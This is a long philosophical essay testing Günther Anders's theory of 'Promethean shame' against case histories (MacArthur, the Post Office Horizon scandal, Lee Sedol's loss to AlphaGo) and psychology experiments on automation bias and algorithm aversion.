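Some philosophers would doubt that what T. felt was shame, because he had nobody to be ashamed in front of. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a jealous man looking through a keyhole. The man is absorbed in what he sees, and feels ashamed only when he hears footsteps in the corridor, because now somebody sees him. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that an imagined onlooker is enough, but that it has to be somebody whose opinion the ashamed person would respect. A lathe can't be that onlooker, because it has no opinions.

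Anders met a version of this argument from an opponent who pointed out that machines have no eyes. He replied that people naturally feel that things are looking at them, until they start to theorise about it. He noted that even Robinson Crusoe did not walk around his island naked. He asked his readers to concentrate on the thought that their table, chair and even mirror have never seen them, and predicted that they would find it very strange. He also thought that shame comes before the sense of being seen. People feel ashamed in front of something superior, and so it seems to them to be looking.

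The furniture experiment is rather effective, but Crusoe's case is weak evidence. He grew up among people in York, so if he felt watched on the island, it was more likely by someone he remembered, such as his mother, than by the palm trees. A person beside a machine may likewise be imagining a human judge, such as an employer or a cleverer brother.

Promethean shame is supposed to need no audience, but T. had a real one. He was on a guided tour, and by Anders's own account the friend beside him had stopped looking at the machines to stare at him. Being stared at could by itself have made T. put his hands behind his back. To find out whether a machine can take the place of a human onlooker, researchers would have to observe how people react to it when no one else is present or likely to hear about it.

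### Asking the person concerned

Anders never reports asking T. what was the matter. Schraube (2003), in *Der Blick vom Turm*, considers this sort of omission typical of him. Schraube argues that Anders wanted to include the individual's point of view but mostly only acted as if he were doing so. For example, when Anders wondered what fascinated Japanese gamblers about pachinko, a kind of upright pinball, he wrote "let us ask the man himself", but then discussed how work had changed instead of talking to a gambler.

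Anders's usual method was to study a device and work out what it would do to people. He called this torturing things until they confess. Schraube admires the method and thinks later research on technology has caught up with it. But the method reveals only what a device encourages people to do, and people may respond in different ways. Schraube acknowledges that television was still new in Europe when Anders analysed it in the early 1950s, so he had few viewers to ask.

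Schraube takes his title, which means "the view from the tower", from one of Anders's fables. A woman at the top of a viewing tower sees a lorry run over her son, who looks as small as a toy from there. She refuses to go down, because at the bottom she would be in despair. Schraube thinks Anders knew how hard it was to come down from his own tower, but points out that Anders sometimes did, as when he visited Hiroshima survivors in hospital.

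Anders's best reply is a passage from 1965, quoted by Schraube, in which he wrote that everyone is a barometer from which he can read the weather of the age, because whatever happens to other people could happen to him too. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, and Anders had more relevant experience than most philosophers because he had worked in a factory. But one person's introspection can't show whether a feeling comes from the age or from his own circumstances. Anders was a refugee with a doctorate, doing odd jobs in a foreign language, so if he felt useless on an assembly line, that may have had little to do with the machine.

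### Owners and grudges

Alberto Toscano and Christian Fuchs, who both write in the Marxist tradition, argue that someone who thinks only about people and machines may overlook who owns the machines. Suppose a supermarket cashier feels worthless beside a new row of self-service tills. The company bought the tills, decided how many cashiers it still needed, and kept the money it saved. If the company has just cut her hours, that is enough to explain how she feels without a theory about birth.

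Anders partly recognized this when he remarked that the world of machines is no more the workers' to take pride in than it is their property. He could also reply that ownership explains why the cashier might be angry or afraid, but not why she would side with the tills and despise herself. That is a fair point, if she does despise herself. One could compare her with a baker who owns the machine that kneads her dough. The machine is stronger than the baker and never gets tired, so if using it doesn't make the baker feel inferior, the cashier's trouble probably lies with her employer.

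In a 2024 article in *The Harvard Review of Philosophy*, the philosopher Babette Babich calls Promethean shame "technological ressentiment." Friedrich Nietzsche used the French word *ressentiment* for the grudge of weak people who cannot defeat the strong and take revenge by condemning them. Babich connects the shame with the way people now adapt to their devices and even pay for the subscriptions through which others watch them. Ursitti's *Promethean Shame as the Hidden Instrumentum Redemptionis Humanae* (2021) gives the shame a more hopeful role, since the Latin in the title means an instrument of human redemption.

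Babich's reading fits some behaviour that Anders's doesn't, such as the delight people take in a chatbot's stupid mistakes. But a grudge should make people act differently from the shame Anders described. The deserter in his essay admires the machines and has joined their side, so he should be inclined to follow their advice, while someone with a grudge should want to reject it. If both count as Promethean shame, then following machines and refusing to follow them both confirm the theory, which is the same problem as before.

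### Writers who say AI proves him right

Babich also wrote the Political Theology essay, where she says that people faced with AI defer "almost automatically". She makes that remark while explaining the Promethean gap, not the shame. She says people defer because they think the machine is faster and more accurate than they are, and because using it is "certainly: easier". Those are good reasons to use a spelling checker, and a person without shame could have them.

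In an opinion article for SSE Riga, Kravcenko makes the stronger claim that people build machines they do not understand and then conclude that they themselves must be inadequate. Kravcenko adds that people readily treat language models as authorities simply because the models seem to resemble them. This is almost the reverse of Anders's idea, since T. felt small because the machines were so unlike him. It might still be true, but the article offers no data for it. Kravcenko also blames the constant pressure to adopt AI at work and at university, and people under that pressure may use a tool without admiring it.

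The American writer Nicholas Carr drew on Anders in a 2026 essay on generative AI, which he thinks takes away people's pride in what they make. According to Carr, a person who uses AI to "write" something will always know that he is a fraud and always be ashamed, even if he is in denial about it. Carr also thinks the shame spreads to people who never use AI. He quotes the thriller writer Andrea Bartz, who dreads readers asking whether she really wrote her books.

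Carr has probably noticed something real, but it differs somewhat from the shame Anders described. A man who passes off a machine's work as his own may be ashamed of cheating, and he would have the same reason for shame if he had copied from his sister. Bartz fears an accusation she believes is false, whereas an ashamed person believes the accusation is true. Carr also borrows the weakest part of Anders's argument when he adds that ashamed people may be in denial, because then no writer who is happy using AI can count as evidence against him.

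### Four reasons to follow a machine

None of these writers compares shame with other reasons people might defer. A hospital pharmacist might be about to approve a dose of ten milligrams when a computer program recommends five, and approve five instead. There are at least four explanations for this.

She may trust the program because it has a better record than she does on this kind of question. She may want to save effort, because checking the dose would take ten minutes and forty prescriptions are waiting. She may defer because the hospital expects staff to follow the program, and she would have to justify herself if she overruled it and the patient came to harm. Or she may feel inferior to the program by nature and believe that someone like her has no business contradicting it. Only this last explanation is close to Anders's.

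Justified trust explains more deference than one might expect. Suppose a person and a machine answer the same yes-or-no questions. The person is right 70% of the time and the machine 90%, and their errors are independent, so the machine is no more likely to be wrong when the person is. Out of a hundred questions, only the machine will be right on about 27 (0.9 × 0.3) and only the person on about 7 (0.7 × 0.1). These are the 34 questions on which they disagree, so when they disagree, the person should expect the machine to be right about 79% of the time (27/34).

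If she always defers, she will be right on ninety questions instead of seventy. To do this, she needs only a rough idea of her own record and the machine's, not feelings of inferiority. An observer who saw her give up her own answer thirty-four times might well think that she had lost confidence in herself, but each time she would be choosing the answer more likely to be right.

Now suppose the machine is right only 60% of the time. It will be right when she is wrong on about 18 questions (0.6 × 0.3), and she will be right when it is wrong on about 28 (0.7 × 0.4). When they disagree, the machine is right only about 39% of the time (0.18/0.46), so she should keep her own answer. In general, if she knows nothing else about a question, she does better to side with whichever has the better record.

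In practice, errors are often not independent, because some questions are hard for everybody. This changes the figures but not the advice. If the person is right 70% of the time and the machine 90%, the machine will be right in at least 75% of their disagreements, however the errors overlap. If the machine is right only 60% of the time, it will be right in at most 43% of them.

The advice does change with how sure the person is about a particular question. The 70% figure is an average, and the pharmacist may know some drugs very well. Suppose she has good reason to be 95% sure of her answer about one of them, while the program is still right 90% of the time. If they disagree, the program has only about a 32% chance of being right (0.045/0.14), so she should overrule it. Someone who defers out of justified trust should therefore defer less often on the questions she knows best.

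### Telling the reasons apart

The four explanations lead to different predictions, at least in simple cases.

| Why the person defers | If correct answers earn a larger reward | Confidence | Self-worth | When nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | She still follows a machine with a better record, and takes more care over which one to follow | She defers less on questions where she has good reason to be sure | Makes no difference among people of equal skill | She defers as often as before |
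| Saving effort | She checks more and defers less when the machine is wrong | She may feel sure without having checked | Makes no difference | She defers as often or more, since nobody sees her skip the check |
| Authority or liability | Little changes unless she is also safe from blame | She may defer even when she is sure that the machine is wrong | Makes no difference | She goes back to her own answer |
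| Felt inferiority | She goes on deferring, even where it costs her money | She doubts herself even where her own record is better | People who think less of themselves defer more, and reassurance makes them defer less | She defers as often as before, if the machine itself is what she feels small beside |

A real person may have several of these reasons at once. The pharmacist may trust the program and also be glad of the ten minutes. As the table shows, watching people in private could separate fear of blame from the other explanations, but not trust from felt inferiority, since both predict that people will go on deferring. To separate those two, researchers need to find out what people think of themselves and compare people who are equally good at the task. Otherwise, people with low opinions of themselves may defer more only because they are right less often and know it.

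Overreliance would not prove hidden shame either. If the pharmacist follows a program with a worse record than hers, justified trust doesn't explain why, but she may be tired, afraid of her manager, or wrong about how good the program is.

Even clear evidence that people feel inferior to machines would not be enough to show Promethean shame, because people can feel inferior to other people too. A researcher could give two groups the same advice with the same record of accuracy, telling one group that it comes from a machine and the other that it comes from a human expert. If people in both groups think equally little of themselves, they are reacting to a better adviser, whether or not it is a machine. For Anders to be right, people would have to feel worse when compared with the machine, and for reasons connected to having been born rather than made.

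A defender of Anders might argue that the most ashamed people in the experiment would hide their shame by boldly overruling the machine. Some might, but the defender would have to predict this before seeing the results and specify who would do it. For example, the defender could predict that people who have just lost to the machine will overrule it more often than people who have just beaten it. If those who lost overruled it less often, the defender could not then count their obedience as evidence of shame.

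## Case histories: General MacArthur, the Post Office accounts and a Go champion

Most of the people in Anders's essay, including the dying man in the hospital, the worker who fell behind the belt and T., are impossible to trace. Anders included one famous man, the American general Douglas MacArthur, because he wanted at least one publicly documented case of a machine putting a human being to shame, but the public record does not support his account.

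Two later cases are better documented than General MacArthur's. In one, the British Post Office trusted its accounting software over the people who ran its branches. In the other, a champion of the board game Go lost to a computer program and later stopped competing. For all three cases, it helps to ask who deferred to the machine, what they felt, and what evidence there is.

### The general and the "electric brain"

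Anders's essay on shame, *Über prometheische Scham*, presents the story as an open secret. At the start of the Korean War, MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, proposed measures that could have set off a third world war, and his superiors took the decision away from him. According to Anders, they handed it to an "Electric Brain" rather than make it themselves or find somebody wiser, because only statements made by objects now count as objective. He thought they had no particular reason to distrust MacArthur's intelligence beyond the fact that his brain was human.

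The operators then "fed" the machine data about the American and enemy economies. It could use only numbers, so they entered dead people and ruined countries as profits or losses and left out whether the war would be just. Within seconds the machine returned a "no", because the war would be a losing business. Anders thought this was very lucky, perhaps for all humanity. He also called the episode the most momentous defeat people had ever inflicted on themselves, because they had put such a question to a thing and waited for its answer. He thought a "yes" would have been no more degrading.

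In the sequel, MacArthur leaves the army and becomes president of an office-machine company. Anders conceded that this might be a coincidence, or that the company might simply have made the best offer. He preferred to think that MacArthur wanted revenge, because this was the only place where he could give orders to machines and humiliate them. Anders labelled this part "Philosophy Fiction". In a note, he suggested that a novelist might continue the story by having MacArthur discover that he cannot run the company without consulting the machines either.

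Anders applied that label only to the sequel. He told the story of the electric brain as fact but cited no source in the text or the notes, and no independent source is known.

The documented dispute was between people. In December 1950, after China had entered the war, MacArthur proposed to blockade the Chinese coast, bomb Chinese industry and bring in Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, turned him down in January. They wanted to keep the war inside Korea, partly because they feared the Soviet Union would take advantage of a larger one. MacArthur kept arguing in public. In March he issued his own statement, which spoiled a peace approach President Truman was preparing, and on 5 April the Republican leader in the House of Representatives read out a letter in which MacArthur wrote that there was "no substitute for victory".

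Truman spent the next few days consulting his secretaries of state and defence, his adviser Averell Harriman and General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Chiefs met on 8 April and agreed that MacArthur should go. Truman announced the dismissal in the early hours of 11 April, explaining that MacArthur could not give "wholehearted support" to government policy. The Senate then questioned most of these people for weeks. Bradley told the senators that MacArthur's strategy would have led to the wrong war with the wrong enemy. The witnesses' reasons for the dismissal concerned allies, the Russians and a president's authority over his generals.

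Truman had very few electronic computers to consult, and those in operation were mostly used for firing tables, the physics of bombs and other scientific problems. The Census Bureau accepted the first UNIVAC, the earliest American computer built for sale, less than two weeks before the dismissal. Perhaps the nearest thing to Anders's machine was an Air Force project called SCOOP, whose mathematicians used a computer in Washington to plan supplies and studied how American industries depended on one another. Working out how much aluminium an air fleet needs is very different from deciding whether to bomb China. A garbled report of the project could have reached Anders, but this is only a guess.

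The later part of the story is more accurate. MacArthur did become chairman of Remington Rand in 1952. The company made typewriters and punched-card machines and had bought the firm that was developing UNIVAC. But it already employed another famous general, Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project. Remington Rand sold equipment to the government, so it had good reason to hire such men, and the salary would have attracted them.

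A few months after MacArthur arrived, the company's own staff overruled its computer. On election night in November 1952, CBS used a UNIVAC to forecast the presidential result from early returns. Commentators expected a close race, but the computer forecast a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower. The staff did not believe it, so they withheld the forecast and adjusted the program until it gave a closer result. Later that night, they admitted on air that the first forecast had been right.

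Even as a parable, the MacArthur story does not link deference to shame. The officials defer to the machine, and Anders writes that humanity felt no shame on this occasion at publicly shaming itself. MacArthur himself does not defer, since his superiors overrule him. Anders presents the case as an example of *Beschämung*, or being put to shame, which can happen to someone who feels no shame.

The real MacArthur showed few signs of shame. He probably felt humiliated, since his wife had to tell him in Tokyo that he had been dismissed, after an aide heard the news on the radio. But an ashamed man would have agreed with the verdict, and MacArthur went home to enormous parades, addressed Congress and told the Senate for three days that his plan had been right.

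Anders mentions another kind of shame here, remarking that people who realise they may owe their lives to a machine's "no" could well sink into the ground. He explains in a note that this differs from Promethean shame, because these people are ashamed that Promethean shame exists, and that their reaction may be the first remedy for it. The idea is attractive, but readers who felt this shame because of this story would be ashamed of something that apparently never happened.

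The story still circulates. Political Theology retells it as the beginning of the outsourcing of war, without addressing whether it is true. It also refers to "the resulting damage and death", although in Anders's version the machine prevented a larger war.

### The Post Office accounts

In 1999 the Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who run most of these branches under contract, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. If the till held less, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to make up the shortfall. A High Court judge found in December 2019 that Horizon had errors that could produce shortfalls when no money was missing, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions.

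Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, and by the end of September 2026 some 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation. The retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. It covers what the sub-postmasters suffered and how the authorities compensated them. The other five volumes will tell the history of the affair from the beginning. Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July 2026 that he was still some months from finishing them.

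Deference to the computer may not explain everyone's conduct at the Post Office, because Williams's report makes it doubtful that everybody who vouched for Horizon believed in it. He did trace the harm to "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*. But he was also satisfied that senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the older version could give false data. He found that some Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew of "bugs, errors and defects" in the later version, according to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, quotes the finding that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

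A manager who maintains a fiction wants other people to defer to it but does not defer himself. Some investigators and lawyers probably did believe the figures, which were easy to believe because they showed that somebody owed their employer money. People can accept that someone else owes a debt without feeling inferior to a computer.

### Paying up and believing it

The sub-postmasters are a more interesting case, because many of them paid the shortfalls that Horizon showed. At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster had to declare that the cash in the branch matched Horizon's figure before she could begin the next one. If the cash was short, she could put in her own money, accept a debt to the Post Office, or declare cash she did not have. Declaring false cash kept the branch open but was the crime of false accounting. The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused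 by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated them as liable for every loss.

The BBC says sub-postmasters were "forced" to repay the money, often tens of thousands of pounds. Some used their life savings and others went bankrupt. Leanne Young, who ran a branch in Bristol from 2006 to 2009, says that she and her parents had to sell their homes to pay off her debt after the Post Office falsely prosecuted her. Payments made under such pressure are almost no evidence of what the person believed. A tenant may pay a gas bill he knows is wrong because the company has threatened to cut him off.

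Some sub-postmasters never believed the figures. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno in Wales, refused to cover the losses, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Lee Castleton in Bridlington rang the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. He then fought the Post Office in court without a lawyer, lost, and had to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him. The other sub-postmasters had good reason to be afraid of the Post Office, whatever they thought of themselves or of Horizon.

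Others believed the figures without blaming themselves. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, at first suspected her staff of stealing. She was still deferring to the machine in the full sense, because she had accepted that the shortfall it showed was real. She went to prison in 2010, while pregnant.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, genuinely doubted herself. She rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000 and watched it double as she followed the instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. She has said in interviews that the Post Office convinced her it was all her fault, and that she believed this because she was no good with computers.

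Hamilton's case is the closest of these to what Anders had in mind, because she concluded that the defect was in herself rather than in the machine. But the helpline had falsely told many callers that nobody else was having problems, which made it more reasonable for them to blame themselves.

For example, a sub-postmistress might think it equally likely that the software or she herself had caused the loss. She might also put the chance of hearing that no other branch had the problem at 10% if the software were faulty and 90% if the mistake were hers. When the helpline lies to her that she is the only one, she reasons correctly in lowering the probability that the software is at fault from 50% to 10% (0.05/0.50).

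The lie also led her to compare herself with the thousands of other sub-postmasters who apparently managed the same system without trouble, and she seemed worse than they were. A person can feel that sort of inferiority about using a photocopier. It concerns other people's skill with a machine and has nothing to do with having been born rather than made.

Later events fit this explanation. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters. Later that year Bates and others held a meeting in a village hall in Warwickshire, where people who had each thought they were the only one shared their experiences. They formed a campaign against the Post Office, and eventually 555 claimants took it to court. These events don't entirely exclude Anders's explanation, because someone ashamed before an excellent machine might also recover on hearing that the machine was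 poor. But these people recovered their confidence by meeting others in the same trouble, a decade before a judge ruled on the software.

### Shame before the neighbours

Many sub-postmasters were ashamed. According to Payne, 59 people had contemplated suicide and 10 had attempted it. *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*, in Scottish Legal News, reports Williams's view that the affair may have contributed to at least 13 deaths. These figures don't separate shame from debt, illness or fear of prison, and it would be wrong to guess at the causes from a distance. But the accounts often describe people losing their standing where they lived. A village sub-postmaster handles everyone's pensions, and Lloyd writes that communities shunned some of those the Post Office accused.

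Anders's endnote on shame in general is relevant here. He claimed that people feel shame even when they are accused unjustly, and especially then. An innocent person who is accused becomes guilty in other people's eyes, and he is ashamed of being the person they see. Anders added that this shame can convince him that he is guilty. He said this had happened hundreds of times under dictatorships, where people had to defend before a jury things they had done for good reasons, and ended up persuading both the jury and themselves of their guilt.

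That describes some of the sub-postmasters better than anything in his account of machines. It explains how an honest woman could come to believe she had done wrong, and how her distress could look like guilt to an investigator. It requires an accuser and an audience. The same could have happened with a paper ledger if the Post Office had insisted just as firmly that the ledger was right.

The software did make a difference, because a sub-postmaster could have checked a ledger line by line but often could not trace Horizon's totals to their causes. The worker on Anders's assembly line could at least see the part he had missed. The sub-postmaster had good reason to feel helpless, since the Post Office had left her without access to the evidence.

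### A legal rule for trusting computers

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended that Parliament repeal the section. Since 2000 criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If the defendant can show that the software may have gone wrong, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

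Mason says in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that, in principle, a defendant needs rather little to overturn the presumption. In practice a sub-postmaster could seldom produce even that. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that sub-postmasters were not IT experts and could not do the forensic accounting needed to find a fault. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known errors, and the Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself. Under the presumption, Misra in effect had to find a fault in a system whose records her prosecutor controlled.

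The law that presumes computers to be right is weaker evidence for Anders than it seems, because it did not arise from a sense of human inferiority. English courts had long presumed that mechanical devices such as traffic lights were in working order, and the Law Commission treated computers the same way, which few people would find humiliating. The Commission thought section 69 put people with perfectly good records to pointless trouble, and it relied on an academic's opinion that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. That opinion proved disastrous in the Horizon cases.

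The presumption remained in force until at least spring 2026. The ministry asked in January 2025 for views on reforming it. In February 2026 the law reform group JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) argues that AI and deepfakes make such a safeguard more important.

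The clause before the House of Lords that month would have brought back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). A different clause in March would have removed the presumption and let the parties challenge the reliability of the evidence under rules of court. On 10 March Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, complained in a speech published on Parallel Parliament that the outcome left the "absurdity" in place. He pressed the minister to pursue the matter through civil as well as criminal procedure rules.

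Because the presumption is a legal rule rather than a feeling, it applies equally to all judges, whatever they privately think of computers. Parliament could abolish it quickly, and judges would then stop deferring to computers in this way even if their opinions of them hadn't changed.

### The champion who lost

People trusted Horizon when they should not have, but the program that beat Lee Sedol really was better than he was, so his case is closer to Anders's idea. Lee, a South Korean, had won eighteen international titles at Go, a game in which two players place black and white stones on a grid and each tries to surround more territory. In March 2016 he played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind. He had predicted that he would win by five games to nil or four to one, but he lost by four to one.

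After losing the third game, which settled the match, Lee apologised for failing to meet people's expectations and said he had felt powerless. He also said the defeat was his own, not humanity's. He was delighted to win the fourth game, and said he had never been congratulated so much for a single win. At the end of the match he said he did not necessarily think AlphaGo was superior to him, and that people could still do more against it. But he admitted that its moves had made him wonder whether what he had learned about Go was right.

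A man ashamed of being human would be expected to blame his loss on being human. Lee instead took the blame as an individual. He also addressed his apology to other people, the many who had hoped he would win.

Lee's later statements give Anders more support. When he retired in November 2019, aged 36, he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that he would not be at the top even if he became number one, because there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that his entire world was collapsing, and that he retired because he could no longer enjoy the game.

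Lee's 2019 remark expresses Promethean shame more clearly than anything else in these cases. He counted machines among his competitors, although sprinters don't count motorcycles when they ask who is the fastest in the world. He could have gone on being the best human player, but he felt that this was no longer worth having. In Anders's terms, he had accepted a ranking in which people and products compete for the same places.

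But Lee also complained that the machines had spoiled Go. He had learned it as an art, in which two people make something together, and he felt that AI had turned it into something like checking one's moves against an answer sheet. Unlike the deserter in Anders's essay, Lee kept his own standard and found the new game worse. This sounds much more like grief for an art than shame at having been born rather than made.

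He had other reasons to stop. He was past the age at which most Go champions play their best, and stronger young players were coming up. In 2016 he had left the professional players' association in a quarrel over its share of his prize money. His own explanation may still be true, since people often have several reasons for leaving a job and mention the one that interests them most. But people usually avoid whatever they feel ashamed before, and he chose to play his farewell match in December 2019 against another program, HanDol, in front of the cameras.

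The Chinese champion Ke Jie, then nineteen, lost all three of his games to a stronger version of AlphaGo in May 2017 and wept during the last one. He went on to win more world titles, so losing to a superior machine is not enough by itself to make a champion withdraw.

### How other players used the machines

Lee's story is more about despair than deference, because he did not start following the machine's advice, though other professionals did. Free programs as strong as AlphaGo became available within about two years of the match, and players began to use them at home to check their games. For any position, a program shows which move it rates highest and how much each alternative would lower the player's chance of winning. Professionals soon took up openings that their teachers would have corrected.

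In a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how good each move was compared with the one the program would have chosen. The average quality had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and these were better than earlier novelties.

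A player could raise his score on this measure just by memorising the program's top choices, because the program rates those moves as best. Copying accounts for part of the improvement, but players also improved on moves where they departed from the program's choice, which suggests that they had learned something about the game. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, who studied about 750,000 moves from 2015 to 2019, found that players improved mainly by making fewer and less serious mistakes. The gains were larger in the opening and among younger players.

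Studying with a program is also different from deferring to it during play. Tournament rules forbid players to consult one, so a professional who studies with a program still has to choose her own moves in a game. If she plays a move because the program rated it highly in a similar position, she has good reason to trust the program, since it beats everyone she knows. Some players may feel inferior to the program while they study, but we can't infer this from the improvement in their moves.

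Hardly anyone had lost to a machine more publicly than Lee. He stopped competing, while players who had suffered no public defeat by AlphaGo learned from programs like it. If shame were what made people follow machines, Lee should have been among the most eager to follow them. One man's retirement can't show that distress makes people less likely to take a machine's advice, but it does show that distress and deference don't always occur together.

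### What single cases can and cannot show

One good case would prove that Promethean shame exists. Someone would have to say, without prompting from a philosopher, that a machine made her ashamed of having been born rather than built, and ideally she would have written this down at the time. Lee's remark about an undefeatable entity perhaps meets a third of that standard. Hamilton's self-blame meets less of it, because someone on the telephone was lying to her.

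A single case can also refute a sweeping claim. Misra's suspicion of her staff is a counterexample to the claim that people who accept a machine's verdict must think less of themselves, and would be even if every other sub-postmaster had felt worthless.

Case histories are very poor at showing how common something is. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* notes that Williams built his account of the suffering partly on 17 individual stories, which he picked with care. Such stories are a good way to make ministers understand what happened, but nobody should calculate percentages from them. A sub-postmistress who found that she had typed 50 instead of 5 and corrected it did not give evidence to anyone. Similarly, reporters went back to the Go champion who said his world was collapsing, and had less reason to seek out a middling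 professional who found the new programs fun.

Memory is another difficulty, because most of the sub-postmasters described their self-doubt after the courts had ruled against Horizon. Somebody who now knows that she was right may remember having suspected the software all along, or may remember her self-blame as worse than it was because it now seems so unfair. Letters, diaries and recordings of helpline calls from the time would be better evidence than recollections given fifteen years later. Lee relied less on memory, since he gave his press conferences within hours of each game, though he was speaking in front of cameras.

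Researchers also cannot rerun a case with one thing changed, so they cannot find out whether Hamilton would have blamed herself if the helpline had told her the truth, or whether Lee would have kept playing if a human prodigy had beaten him as badly. Answering such questions requires studying many people who face the same machine but hear different things about it.

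## Experiments on following machine advice

Psychologists have run experiments on whether people follow machine advice since the 1990s. They give many people the same task, show some of them a machine's advice, and count how often people take it. To know whether someone has deferred, they also need to know what she would have answered on her own, so they either ask for her answer before showing her the advice or compare her with people who never see any. In most of these experiments the machine is sometimes wrong, because we learn very little from watching people follow a machine that is always right.

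### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known early experiments in 1999. The 80 volunteers were students using a basic simulator, but Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

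Students used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. Skitka's team warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

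The aid failed to announce six of the hundred events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

These errors show overreliance on the aid, because checking the gauges or the map would have prevented them. But checking took attention away from the joystick, and the students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

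The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time, so they weren't in awe of it. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is perfect), and so did those who thought it made them more accurate (0.59). These answers suggest that students followed the aid to save effort and because they trusted it.

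Skitka also asked the students how difficult they had found the task, using a scale that included whether they felt uncomfortable or nervous about their performance. Those who found it easier obeyed more of the wrong instructions. If students had obeyed because they felt inferior to the machine, the nervous ones would probably have obeyed most. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only 39 students, and some of them may have been nervous because they were checking every gauge.

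In a second experiment, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did an instruction to verify everything or the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's messages. The only measure that helped was teaching students beforehand about the two errors people make with automated aids. Those students obeyed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

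Researchers have also tried making people answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer of these errors when held accountable for accuracy. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect of imposed accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable regardless checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

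Fear of blame can't be the whole explanation for deference, since nobody in the simulator would have punished a student for overruling the aid. It may still matter a great deal in a hospital. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because it implies that these errors have a single cause when they have several.

### Aversion and appreciation

Other researchers found people ignoring machines they should have followed. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers and predict from applications how well real students had done. A statistical model predicted the same students' performance from the same data. Some participants first practised on 15 students and saw how far off both they and the model had been. Others saw only their own results, only the model's, or neither. Everyone then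 chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model was better, and everyone should have chosen it, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when 1,036 people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, even though the participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

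Participants lost confidence in the model when they saw it make mistakes, but mostly kept their confidence in themselves after seeing their own larger mistakes. When they were equally confident in both, most bet on themselves. They mostly backed themselves even after comparing themselves with a machine that usually did better, which is almost the reverse of what Anders thought he saw at the exhibition.

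If people rejected the model out of bravado, to hide their shame, those who had just lost to it should have rejected it more often than those who had just beaten it. Dietvorst and colleagues' significance tests imply the opposite. The difference between people who had and hadn't seen the model's results grows when the minority who beat it are included, so that minority must have chosen the model least often. People who lost were somewhat more willing to follow the model, as we would expect if the choice depended on trust, though they still followed it less often than they should have.

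In another of the five studies, 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. They chose the model more often than people who were choosing between the model's predictions and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose own judgement the algorithm threatens to replace, though they are cautious because this compares two separate studies. If they are right, a threat to a person's sense of competence makes her less likely to defer to the algorithm.

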